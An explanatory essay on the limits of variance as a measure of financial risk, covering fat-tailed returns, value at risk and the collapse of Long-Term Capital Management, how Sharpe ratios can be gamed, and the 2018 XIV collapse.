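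Most economists went back to finite variance. In his 1976 textbook, *Foundations of Finance*, Fama treated monthly stock returns as close enough to normal for practical work. Other researchers found direct evidence against stable laws. If returns followed a stable law, the exponent would be the same for daily, weekly and monthly returns. But Grabchak and Samorodnitsky's *Do Financial Returns Have Finite or Infinite Variance?* cites a 1988 study in which the estimated exponent rose from daily to weekly to monthly returns. Many later measurements agree.

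Grabchak and Samorodnitsky offer an explanation under which both sides are partly right. Returns may follow a power law with an exponent below 2 only up to some large size, beyond which the probabilities fall much faster. This is plausible because markets have rules that limit price swings. The variance is then finite, but the data can look as if it were infinite. In one of their simulations, the draws had an exponent of 1.5 and a cutoff at 70, 140 times the smallest possible size. Sums of 50 draws closely resembled a stable law with infinite variance. Sums of 300 clearly did not, and sums of 1,000 looked normally distributed. Daily returns could therefore appear to fit Mandelbrot's model even if returns over longer periods appear to fit Bachelier's.

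In such a case the variance exists but depends heavily on where the cutoff is. In their example, the variance is about 8 with the cutoff at 70. Moving the cutoff to 280 would raise the variance to 17, but only about one draw in 1,900 would fall between 70 and 280. An analyst with a few years of daily data could easily have no observations in that range.

### An exponent of 3, or 1.8 in disguise

Much larger data sets became available in the 1990s. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (1998), Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues analysed every trade on three American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They computed price changes over five-minute intervals for the 1,000 largest companies and divided each company's changes by its own standard deviation, which gave about 40 million observations. A power law fitted moves between 2 and 100 standard deviations, with a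 tail exponent of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. One-minute changes in the S&P 500 from 1984 to 1996 gave similar exponents.

An exponent near 3 implies a finite variance and rules out a stable law. It also implies that the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the returns, is infinite, because each doubling of a return multiplies its fourth power by 16 but divides its probability by only about 8.

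Weron replied in *Levy-stable distributions revisited* (2001) that the usual methods can give an estimate near 3 when the true law is stable with an exponent of 1.8. Weron generated 10,000 draws from such a law and estimated the exponent as 2.89 from the slope of the tail on a double-logarithmic graph. With a million draws, and using only the most extreme, the estimate fell to 1.83. The tail of a stable law with an exponent close to 2 is steep at first and settles to its final slope only at extreme values, which small samples hardly reach. Mandelbrot had already pointed this out in 1963 for exponents above about 1.5.

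*On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations* (2011) makes the same point about Mexico's main share index. Earlier researchers had estimated the index's tail exponents at about 3.6 and 3.5. The paper instead fitted a stable law with an exponent of 1.64, and showed that 2,502 simulated draws from one with an exponent of 1.7 gave an estimate of 2.14.

The size of the sample does not fully answer this objection. Weron noted that the forty million observations consist of 1,000 separate records of 40,000 observations each, with strong correlations among them. Estimates of the tail exponent for individual companies ranged from 1.5 to 5.5. In the S&P 500 data, falls of between 20 and 100 standard deviations followed a line with an exponent below 2. Weron conceded that this evidence does not show that returns follow a stable distribution, only that an estimate near 3 is not enough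 to rule one out.

*Essays on Power Laws and Financial Markets* (Fathi, 2025) describes an exponent near 3 as the consensus but includes a study that challenges it. In that study, Fathi, Klaus Grobys and Janne Äijö examined six equity factors, which are portfolios that economists use to explain stock returns. Most of the six come from models that Fama built with Kenneth French. Those models rely on least-squares regression, whose foundations Fama had questioned in 1963.

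For each factor and each month, the three calculated the realised variance, which is the sum of the squared deviations of that month's daily returns from their mean. They then tested whether the distribution of these monthly variances has an infinite mean, which would imply that the returns have infinite variance. They could not reject an infinite mean for any of the six factors, with p-values from 0.06 to 0.48.

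Their exponents can't be compared directly with Mandelbrot's because they describe the probability density of variances, while his describe the tail of returns. A density exponent is one higher than the tail exponent, and the tail exponent of variances is half that of returns. The published estimates of 1.96 to 2.41 therefore correspond to tail exponents of about 1.9 to 2.8 for returns. A joint test could not reject a common exponent anywhere between 1.7 and 2.5, or 1.4 to 3.0 for returns. The converted range includes both Mandelbrot's 1.7 and the cubic law, so the study fails to reject infinite variance but provides little evidence for it. Fathi also warns that the method can underestimate the exponent if it counts moderately large observations as part of the tail, an error that would favour Mandelbrot's claim of infinite variance.

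In a companion study of exchange rates, Fathi, Grobys and James Kolari examined weekly realised variances for nine currency pairs and found density exponents between 2 and 3 for six of them. These exponents imply that returns have a finite variance but realised variances do not, so the study can be misread as further support for infinite variance in returns. The corresponding tail exponents for returns lie between 2 and 4, which fits the cubic law well.

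The evidence favours a finite variance for most stock returns. The rise in the measured exponent over longer periods is hard to reconcile with a stable law, and Weron's simulations do not explain it. But nobody has excluded an infinite variance, and a finite record of prices may never be enough to exclude it.

### Why an exponent of 3 still causes trouble

Much of Mandelbrot's critique does not depend on infinite variance. If daily changes follow a Student t distribution with a tail exponent of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a fall of 10 in one day and none the next is about 45 times as likely as a fall of 5 on each day. Even with finite variance, large losses therefore tend to arrive in jumps, and a stop-loss order is unreliable when it is most needed.

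The variance also remains hard to estimate. At an exponent of 3, Horváth and Kokoszka's formula makes the error of the sample variance shrink only as n^(−1/3), rather than n^(−1/2). This follows from the rule for adding stable variables. Squared returns have an exponent of 1.5, so in large samples the sum of n of them differs from its expected value by an amount that grows as n^(1/1.5), or n^(2/3). Dividing by n leaves an error that shrinks as n^(−1/3).

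An investor who trusts the sample variance is also more likely to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. For large samples of independent returns with this exponent, the limiting stable law puts two-thirds of the estimates below the true variance. Rarer but larger overestimates offset them.

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, shows how much of the fourth moment of daily returns can come from a single day. He calculated the share contributed by the largest observation for each of 43 economic variables. With 10,000 normally distributed observations, that share would be about 0.6%.

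| Market | Years of data | Share of fourth moment from the largest day |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 79% |
| Nikkei 225 | 23 | 72% |
| FTSE | 25 | 54% |
| Corn | 49 | 18% |
| Gold | 35 | 4% |
| Wheat | 49 | 2% |

The low figures for gold and wheat don't prove that those markets are safe, since their largest day may not have come yet. A day can also produce a high figure while supplying little of the variance. Taleb's numbers imply that the S&P's largest day was a move of about 25 standard deviations, which accounts for about 5% of the sample variance over the 56 years. That day dominates the variance's estimated margin of error, because the standard formula for it uses the fourth moment. An analyst who had applied the formula to the S&P just before that day would have been far too confident in the result.

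The tail exponent, an alternative to the variance, is also hard to estimate. Taleb found an average error of more than 1 across more than 40,000 estimates from different samples and variables. An error of 1 changes the estimated chance of a loss ten times as large as a given large loss by a factor of ten.

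## 1994 to 1998: value at risk and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

In the 1990s banks began to express the risk of a whole portfolio as a single sum of money called value at risk (VaR), the loss that the portfolio has only a given small probability of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's daily VaR is $1 million at the 95% level, the bank should lose more than $1 million on about one day in twenty. *Model Error* (1997), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, described VaR as the current standard for measuring market risk. Less than a year later, Long-Term Capital Management, a prominent hedge fund that relied on VaR, lost 44% of its capital in a month.

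### From a covariance matrix to a sum of money

The most common way to calculate VaR starts from Markowitz's formula. An analyst takes the covariance matrix, a table of every asset's variance and every pair's covariance, and combines it with the portfolio's holdings to get the portfolio's standard deviation σ. If returns are normal, then

VaR = W × (zσ − m),

where W is the portfolio's value, m is its mean return and z is a multiplier from the normal distribution, 1.645 at the 95% level and 2.326 at 99%. For $1 million in the 80–20 mix of the S&P 500 and the Nikkei, with its mean of 6.9% and standard deviation of 16.7%, the 99% VaR for a year is about $319,000. Over a single day the mean is tiny and analysts usually leave it out. They use Bachelier's square-root rule to go from one day to several.

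This calculation uses only the mean and variance of the portfolio's returns, so it has the same flaws as variance. At the 99% level it gives a VaR of 1.3 for policy A, with its one-in-a-million chance of ruin, and 3.7 for the harmless policy B. The economist Cornelis Los writes that VaR covers only the risk that variance or standard deviation measures, which is true of this version. An analyst can also read VaR directly from the real distribution, but that makes policy A look even better. Its chance of ruin is less than one in a hundred, so its true 99% VaR is a gain of 1.

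The normal multiplier adds another error, which grows further out in the tail. In *Value-at-Risk*, a fund manager's critique of the method, Rahl counted large daily moves, up or down, in the Dow Jones Industrial Average over about 29,000 trading days from 1896 to 2011. The table compares those counts with the ones expected from a normal distribution and from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, both with the same variance as the Dow.

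| Moves larger than | Normal | Student t | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 standard deviations | 575 | 794 | 918 |
| 3 standard deviations | 78 | 402 | 480 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.8 | 179 | 202 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.02 | 94 | 87 |
| 8 standard deviations | practically 0 | 24 | 20 |
| 10 standard deviations | practically 0 | 12 | 9 |

At 2.33 standard deviations, the threshold for a 99% VaR under a normal distribution, the normal understates the frequency of larger losses by a factor of 1.6, an error many users could tolerate. At five standard deviations, it understates the frequency by a factor of about 5,000. A Student t distribution with the same variance stays fairly close to the observed frequencies at both thresholds, so most of the error over this long record comes from the multiplier applied to the standard deviation.

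In 1994 the bank J.P. Morgan helped spread VaR by launching RiskMetrics, a VaR system that came with a published covariance matrix (Feridun, 2005, *Value at Risk*). In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against market losses. Banks liked the change because it usually lowered their capital requirements.

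### Convergence trades

In early 1994 John Meriwether, who had led the bond arbitrage group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, started Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) with several former colleagues and the economists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes. LTCM ran a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* (2006), a chapter of a sociologist's book on financial models, describes the fund's trades, based on interviews with the partners and their rivals.

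Most of LTCM's trades were convergence trades, in which it bought one asset and sold a close substitute short (sold a borrowed one, to buy back later), expecting the two prices to converge. For example, a newly issued US Treasury bond costs a little more than a slightly older one because it is easier to resell, and this premium fades as the new bond ages. A trader who buys the older bond and shorts the newer one profits as the premium fades, while a general change in interest rates has little net effect because it moves both prices about equally. But in the 1990s the yields of such 30-year bonds seldom differed by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the trade was worth doing only with a great deal of borrowed money.

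LTCM also traded swaps, contracts to exchange fixed interest for floating interest on the same notional sum. The swap spread is the gap between the fixed rate in these contracts and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity. In one trade on this spread, LTCM built a $5 billion position with $100–125 million of its own capital. About $50 million of this was the safety margin that lenders required, and LTCM kept the rest in reserve against adverse moves. The trade made $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7% of the position but 28–35% of the capital. If the spread had moved the wrong way, LTCM could have waited, because such a trade has to make a profit if the trader can hold it until the bond matures and the swap expires.

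LTCM's partners thought they were being careful. The dollar swap spread had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points a year, but their risk model assumed 0.15. Correlations between their positions had been 0.1 or less over five years, but the model assumed about 0.3. It predicted an annual standard deviation of 14.5% for the fund's value, and the actual figure was 11%. The partners also tested the portfolio against hypothetical disasters, including a stock-market crash and an Italian default, and bought what amounted to insurance against the default. The fund returned about 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996 after fees. LTCM had told investors to expect a standard deviation of 20%, so those who judged the fund by its sample variance would have found it safer than promised.

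### The collapse

At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors. This cut its capital by 36%, to $4.8 billion, but the fund apparently kept its positions the same size. These figures come from the official American inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The dollar risk did not change, but any given loss now took a 56% larger share of the fund's capital. By August 1998 the fund had over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

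LTCM lost $310 million in May 1998 and $450 million in June. On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were typically the ones LTCM had sold short. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the whole month, which left it with $2.3 billion. A textbook case from McGraw Hill reports that the ten-year dollar swap spread reached almost 1 percentage point in September. LTCM had assumed that the spread would vary around 0.30 points with a standard deviation of 0.15, so this was nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

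Some of LTCM's losing bets later proved correct. The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split the income of a single group in a fixed ratio, but Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM had bet that this premium would shrink. It rose above 17% at times during the crisis but had vanished by the spring of 2001, so anyone able to hold the position until then would have made a large profit.

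LTCM's trading partners were entitled to collateral whenever prices moved in their favour, and in markets with hardly any trading they could choose from a wide range of plausible prices. Many expected LTCM to fail and picked prices that gave them more collateral. Eric Rosenfeld, a partner at LTCM, told MacKenzie that this cost the fund about $1 billion on share-index options, nearly half of September's losses. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The old owners kept a stake worth about $400 million. For them this was ruin, because they had no way to recover their losses when prices converged.

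### A loss of nearly nine standard deviations

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, reconstructed the fund's VaR from public information. According to the figures Rahl takes from this work, LTCM put its daily standard deviation at $45 million. Multiplying this by the square root of 21, for the roughly 21 trading days in a month, gives the monthly figure of $206 million. Over a year of 252 trading days, the standard deviation is $714 million, or 15% of $4.8 billion, close to the 14.5% that MacKenzie heard from Meriwether. Multiplying the daily and monthly standard deviations by 2.326 gives 99% limits of $105 million for a day and $480 million for a month.

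August's loss of $1.8 billion was 8.7 of these monthly standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a loss at least that large in any month is about 1.2 in 10^18, or once in 70 quadrillion years, which is five million times the age of the universe. (Rahl gives 80 trillion years for a loss of 8.3 standard deviations, which is too short by a factor of about 20, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.) Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is about 3 in 10,000, or once in 270 years. If nothing is assumed about the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality shows that a monthly standard deviation of $206 million is compatible with a loss this large as often as every six and a half years.

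Fat tails therefore make the August loss much less improbable, but they probably don't fully explain it. LTCM had been trading for about 55 months, and even under the Student t the chance of such a month in that time was below 2%. More likely, the standard deviation was wrong as well. According to Rahl, many of LTCM's models went back only three years, and other recent periods would have given a daily standard deviation of $200 million. That is $917 million a month, which makes August a loss of two standard deviations. The normal distribution then gives it a probability of 2.5% and the Student t 2.1%, so the choice between them hardly matters. Someone who already knows about August can easily pick a period that makes it look ordinary, but an estimate that can quadruple with the choice of period was never precise enough to support a 99% limit.

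The same two choices determine how much capital a fund needs. The table shows how much LTCM would have needed to limit the chance of losing all its capital in one month to a given level.

| Chance of losing everything in a month | Normal, $206 million | Student t, $206 million | Normal, $917 million | Student t, $917 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
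| 1 in 1,000 | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $11.7 billion |

With LTCM's own standard deviation, capital of $4.8 billion looks ample under either distribution. With the higher standard deviation, it is too little to keep the risk to 1 in 1,000 if tails are fat. Fat tails make little difference to the capital needed at a risk of 1 in 100, but more than triple it at 1 in 10,000. The higher standard deviation multiplies every figure by 4.4. Even these amounts cover only one bad month, and LTCM had at least four between May and September.

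### Choosing positions and measuring them with the same matrix

Jorion's central argument is that a fund that uses one covariance matrix both to choose its positions and to measure their risk tends to choose positions whose risk the matrix understates. LTCM's risk estimate was therefore likely to be too low, not merely uncertain.

A trader buys one bond and shorts an equal amount of another, each with a standard deviation of 10%. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2 × 10² × (1 − ρ), in squared percentage points. If many such pairs are available, all with a true correlation of 0.96 and the same expected profit, some will show a correlation of 0.93 in a limited sample and others 0.99. An optimiser gives more weight to the pairs at 0.99, because they seem to offer the same profit for less risk.

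At a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of 1.4%. A fund that targets a standard deviation of 15% of its capital therefore takes positions of 10.6 times its capital on each side. If the true standard deviation of the difference is 2.8%, the fund's is actually 30%, and it rises to 67% if the correlation falls to 0.80 in a crisis. But a risk manager who checks the positions with the original estimates still gets 15%, because the check repeats the calculation used to size them.

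This happens even if every entry in the matrix is correct on average. Let P be the portfolio with the lowest true variance, and Q the one with the lowest estimated variance. Q's estimated variance cannot be higher than P's, or the optimiser would have chosen P. P does not depend on the data, so its estimated variance is correct on average. P's true variance is at most Q's, by definition. So on average Q's estimated variance is no higher than P's true variance, which is no higher than Q's true variance. Except in trivial cases, the estimate for Q is too low on average.

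If returns are normal and independent from one period to the next, the average bias has an exact formula. With 60 monthly returns on 20 assets, the true standard deviation of the chosen portfolio is about 1.5 times the estimate. With 40 assets it is about three times the estimate, even without fat tails. But with three years of daily returns, or about 750 observations, the true standard deviation for 40 assets is less than 6% above the estimate. If LTCM used daily prices, random errors of this kind cannot explain much of a fourfold underestimate.

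The more damaging errors were probably systematic. A few calm years understate the risk of every position that suffers in a crisis, and collecting more observations from the same years would not have corrected this. If two spreads have been equally stable, an optimiser will choose the one that pays more, but the extra profit may well be compensation for a disaster that the sample does not contain. Jorion concludes that LTCM's approach led it to trades that looked like arbitrage in recent data but were also bets on extreme events, much like selling options.

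MacRae and Watkins, in *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, describe a similar selection bias and warn that it also affects banks that use VaR to control their traders. The bias can arise without an optimiser, because traders who want the most profit within a VaR limit have a reason to look for positions whose risk the VaR model misses.

How far this applies to LTCM is uncertain. Rahl writes that the fund treated portfolio choice as an optimisation problem in which it minimised variance. The partners told MacKenzie that they would not enter a trade until they understood why the price gap existed, and that experience of the bond market mattered more than mathematics. They had also used their judgement to raise the volatilities and correlations in the matrix. Jorion worked from public information and had less access than MacKenzie to what happened inside the firm, although the partners had an interest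 in appearing careful. Even if the partners did not find their trades by minimising variance, a low measured risk still allowed them to make those trades larger.

### Leverage, imitation and bad luck

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets treated excessive leverage as the main policy problem. LTCM's loss in August was only 1.4% of its assets, which an investor without debts would hardly have noticed. The managers also had a reason to borrow, because they took 25% of the profits on top of an annual fee of 2%, as Edwards (1999) reports in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. MacKenzie objects that blaming leverage is like blaming a plane crash on the plane taking off. LTCM's leverage ratio in early 1998 was about 27 to 1, which was also the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year.

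Leverage explains why LTCM's losses in August 1998 were so destructive, but not why they were so surprising. It multiplies a fund's losses and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it cannot turn a loss of two standard deviations into one of nearly nine.

The loss of liquidity explains more of the surprise. LTCM assumed in its models that it could reduce its positions quickly without moving prices much. But it held well over 10% of all outstanding contracts in a few futures markets, and when it needed to sell, other firms were also trying to reduce their risks. The Working Group also found that LTCM had diversified across markets but not across strategies. In almost every market, it was betting that the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink.

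MacKenzie thinks imitation made this much worse. Other banks and hedge funds had copied LTCM's trades or found them independently, so they all held parts of one enormous portfolio. On 7 July 1998 Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing its American arbitrage desk, and then quickly sold the desk's positions. Prices moved against everyone with similar positions, and after the Russian default many of them had to sell as well. The correlations between LTCM's positions jumped from 0.1 or less to around 0.7. Even hurricane bonds, which pass the risk of storm damage from insurers to investors, fell by 20% on 2 September, the day news of LTCM's losses leaked out. Hurricanes had not become more likely, but LTCM was known to own some of the bonds.

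To test this idea, MacKenzie looked for markets where imitation and a general rush to safety would have different effects. Swap spreads rose by an average of 0.40 percentage points in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, where LTCM had bet on a fall, but by only 0.06 in France, where it had made the opposite bet. Relative to its early-summer level, the volatility implied by option prices also rose more for the five share indices on which LTCM had sold options heavily than for the Nikkei, on which it had not. The evidence favours imitation but is not conclusive. French spreads started from a lower level, and their proportional rise was 35%, against 56% in the United States. The price data also came from JWM Partners, Meriwether's next fund.

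If MacKenzie is right, the correlations of August 1998 depended on who owned the assets and how much they had borrowed, so no one could have estimated them from earlier prices, however long the record. LTCM's partners had expected some such correlation and tripled the observed figures to allow for it. With thirteen equal positions (LTCM held thirteen major ones), raising every correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the portfolio's standard deviation by only 43%. For it to rise from $45 million a day to $200 million, the volatility of each position would also have to triple.

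VaR may have added to the selling. When prices become more volatile, the measured risk of a position rises, and a trading desk that reaches its VaR limit has to sell. MacKenzie quotes a trader who saw this happen. In a 2002 paper, Jorion argued that regulators' VaR-based capital requirements changed too slowly to have caused the turmoil. His argument defends the 1996 rules better than it defends banks' internal limits, which can take effect within a day.

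Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, doubts that the collapse proves anyone made a mistake. In his example, LTCM's managers knew in January 1998 that their trades had a 99% chance of gaining 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return was 24.05%, which made the trades an excellent bet. If the bad outcome then occurred, the managers had measured the risk correctly and been unlucky. A firm's leaders decide whether to take a known risk, and LTCM's partners had nearly $2 billion of their own money in the fund.

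Stulz is right that a large loss alone is not proof, but it is evidence about whether the true probability was 1% or 25%, which he denies. The loss is 25 times as likely if the probability was 25%. The fund's four good years are evidence for 1%, but if the risk was the same every year, the whole record is still about eight times as likely at 25%. LTCM's claims were also much more specific than those of the managers in this example. Its model put the 99% limit on a month's loss at $480 million, and August's loss was nearly four times that.

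### How much of the failure was variance's fault

Feridun attributes the collapse primarily to LTCM's VaR system, but that explanation seems too simple. A better risk measure would not have stopped trading partners from demanding collateral or other funds from copying the trades. It might have persuaded LTCM's own partners to borrow less, but only if it had used different data. The average loss in the worst months of 1994 to 1997 would also have looked reassuring, because those years contained nothing like August 1998. The multiplier taken from the normal distribution made the estimated chance of disaster far too low, but an analyst can replace it while keeping the same variance.

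Stulz's imaginary bet shows that variance can mislead even when it is measured correctly. The bet has a 1% chance of losing 70%, yet its standard deviation is only 9.5%, well below the 17.8% a year of the S&P 500 in Estrada's figures. The 70% loss is almost ten standard deviations below the mean, so a loss of nearly nine standard deviations can be a fairly ordinary risk that looks impossible when judged by the variance.

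Suppose LTCM's partners had known that, on top of ordinary monthly fluctuations with a standard deviation of $206 million, they would lose an extra $1.8 billion in one month out of a hundred. Including that loss in the variance would have raised the monthly standard deviation to only $273 million. Cutting their positions by a quarter would have brought it back to the original target of $206 million. They would then have met their risk limit while still facing a 1% chance each month of losing an extra $1.4 billion.

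## Strategies that look safe by their variance until they fail, 1999 to 2018

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management had invested heavily in their own fund, so they had little reason to hide its risks from themselves. Many fund managers invest mostly other people's money, and clients judge them by how much the fund earns and how much its returns fluctuate. A manager can look good by both measures by selling insurance against disasters, because the premiums come in steadily until a disaster happens.

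A bet that gains 1% each month with probability 0.995 and otherwise loses 50% has a mean return of 0.995 × 1% − 0.005 × 50% = 0.745% a month. The two outcomes are 51 percentage points apart, so the standard deviation is 51 × √(0.995 × 0.005), or 3.6%. But the chance of five years without a loss is 0.995^60, about 74%, and such a record has a mean of 1% and a variance of zero. An investor can't tell from this record whether the bet is worth taking. If the chance of a loss were 2.5% a month, the bet would lose 0.275% a month on average, but 22% of five-year records would look exactly the same.

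A monthly coin toss that gains 4.34% or loses 2.85% has the same mean and true variance as this bet, but almost any five-year record of the toss will show a standard deviation close to 3.6%. A manager whose bonus shrinks as measured variance grows will therefore prefer the bet to the toss.

The sample variance is unbiased here, meaning that it equals the true variance when averaged over all possible records. If the bet loses once in 60 months, the measured standard deviation is 6.6%. The manager gains because the measured variance is high only after the fund has lost half its money, when there is no bonus left for a variance penalty to reduce. A heavier penalty makes the problem worse, because it lowers the bonus for the coin toss in practically every record but doesn't change the bonus for the bet in 74% of them. Pressure to reduce measured variance therefore shifts risk from everyday fluctuations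 to rare losses that most records don't contain.

### The Sharpe ratio and a fund that sold puts

Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean return above that of a safe asset by the standard deviation. According to *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002), the economist William Sharpe developed it in 1966 to evaluate mutual fund managers. Analysts usually multiply a monthly ratio by √12 to get a yearly one. If the safe asset pays nothing, the bet's true ratio is 0.72 a year, but a record without a loss gives an infinite ratio because its standard deviation is zero. Such a record has a positive probability, so the average measured ratio is also infinite. Rácz (2019) makes this point about a similar strategy in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*.

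By contrast, Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better in the coming year. Buying those and selling the rest short would have earned an average of 64% a year from 1981 to 1999, with no losing year. The Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because the gains varied in size and the ratio counts that variation as risk.

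*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how easily a manager can produce an impressive Sharpe ratio. The fund sells put options on the S&P 500, which give the buyer the right to sell the index at a fixed price, called the strike. The strikes are about 7% below the index when the fund sells the puts, so the fund is insuring buyers against a crash. Each put expires within three months. Lo simulated the fund's trades at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

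| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

Lo writes that such strategies tend to have rather low standard deviations, but this fund's was higher than the index's. Its appeal was its high return relative to its standard deviation. An investor who put 62% of their money in the fund and the rest in cash would have matched the index's standard deviation and earned about 2.4% a month, compared with the index's 1.4%. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, while Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, but it gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months, so a client might well have concluded that it had survived the worst.

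The fund's first trade could have bankrupted it. On 20 December 1991, with the index at 387 and $10 million of capital, the fund sold 2,300 put options with a strike of 360, each covering 100 units of the index, for about $1.1 million. The index had fallen by 20.5% on 19 October 1987, four years before the fund's strong record began. An equal fall after the trade would have taken the index to 308 and left the fund owing about $12 million. After subtracting the premiums, it would have lost about $10.9 million, more than all its capital.

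### Reshaping returns to raise the ratio

A manager can also raise the true Sharpe ratio, the one calculated from the real distribution, without any skill at choosing investments. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the best way to do it for a manager who can trade options freely. Let p be the real probability of some market outcome, and q the probability implied by the price of insurance against it. For crashes q is usually higher than p, because people pay extra for protection when they would need the money most. Taking a loss in some outcome adds to the variance in proportion to p but brings in premiums in proportion to q. The manager should therefore lose most where q/p is highest, and the best return in each outcome is

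x = m + c(1 − q/p),

where x and m are the return and its mean, both measured above the safe rate, and c is a constant that makes the market value of the gains equal that of the losses.

Suppose the real probabilities of a crash, an ordinary year and a boom are 2%, 78% and 20%, while the implied probabilities are 6%, 78% and 16%. Among portfolios with a mean return of 1%, the one with the highest Sharpe ratio earns 3.3% in a boom and 1% in an ordinary year, and loses 21.7% in a crash.

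Goetzmann and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which a share index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. A manager can raise the ratio to 0.743, close to the maximum possible of 0.748, by selling two kinds of option. For each unit of the index held, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the index's starting level and 0.77 calls, which give their buyers the right to buy, with a strike 12% above it. By selling the calls, the manager gives up unusually large gains, which would raise the variance, in return for a steady premium. Because of the puts, the portfolio loses about 3.6 points for every percentage point the index falls beyond the first 12. The portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio than the index, but it would lose more than 70% of its value if the index fell 30%.

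More data would not expose this portfolio, because its ratio really is higher. But the improvement is fairly small. In the same example, the best reshaping raises the ratio by 19% for yearly returns and only 1.4% for monthly ones. Reshaping can't explain why Capital Decimation Partners had twice the index's ratio. Expensive options and the absence of a crash like 1987's probably contributed more.

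If returns so far have averaged less than the safe rate, a manager can maximize the ratio for the whole period by borrowing as much as possible for the remainder. A manager who chases the ratio therefore has a reason to risk ruin after a bad start.

### A measure that managers cannot manipulate

In a 2007 article, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, the same four economists found that such gaming can matter even when trading is expensive. They also set out what a measure needs in order to resist it, and Rácz lists their conditions:

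- It gives each fund a single score.
- The score depends on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund.
- An investor without special information cannot raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark, while one with such information can.
- The measure is consistent with standard theories of how markets set prices.

To meet these conditions, a measure must rise with returns, give each further gain less weight than the one before, and treat each period separately. The result is an average of a power of returns,

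Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σₜ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)],

where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the safe return, T is the number of periods, and Δt is the length of each in years. The constant ρ sets the aversion to risk and is usually between 2 and 4. Θ is the steady yearly return above the safe rate that would earn the same score.

With ρ = 3 and a safe return of zero, the true distribution of the monthly bet scores 2.8% a year if the chance of a loss is 0.5% a month, and −33% if it is 2.5%. A fund that loses everything in any month scores minus infinity, however good its other months were. The measure is a large improvement on the Sharpe ratio, but it still can't detect the risk of a disaster that hasn't appeared in the record. A five-year record without a loss scores 11.9% for either version of the bet, and a record with one loss scores −18%.

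A better score doesn't ensure that managers' pay reflects skill either. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can exploit every pay scheme meant to reward superior performance. They can capture a substantial share of the fees even if clients postpone payment, claw back bonuses or penalize poor results.

### February 2018

In 2010 Credit Suisse began selling exchange-traded notes called XIV, which let ordinary investors bet against stock-market volatility. XIV moved each day in the opposite direction to an index of futures contracts on the VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next month. Holders of XIV therefore gained when markets were calm. The notes' price mostly rose for seven years, apart from sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016. Because of those drops, the variance was never close to zero, but none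 of them was comparable to the loss in February 2018.

On Friday 2 February 2018 each XIV note was worth $108.37, according to Credit Suisse (2018). On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, and by 4 p.m. XIV was down to $72.59. Fifteen minutes later it was worth just over $4, a fall of 96% since Friday. These intraday figures come from *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a ruling by the Second Circuit, an American appeals court. The ruling takes its facts from a complaint by investors who accused the bank of engineering the collapse. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, puts the fall at 84%. Credit Suisse confirmed that XIV had lost at least 80% of its value in a day, which allowed the bank to terminate the notes. Holders received $5.99 for each.

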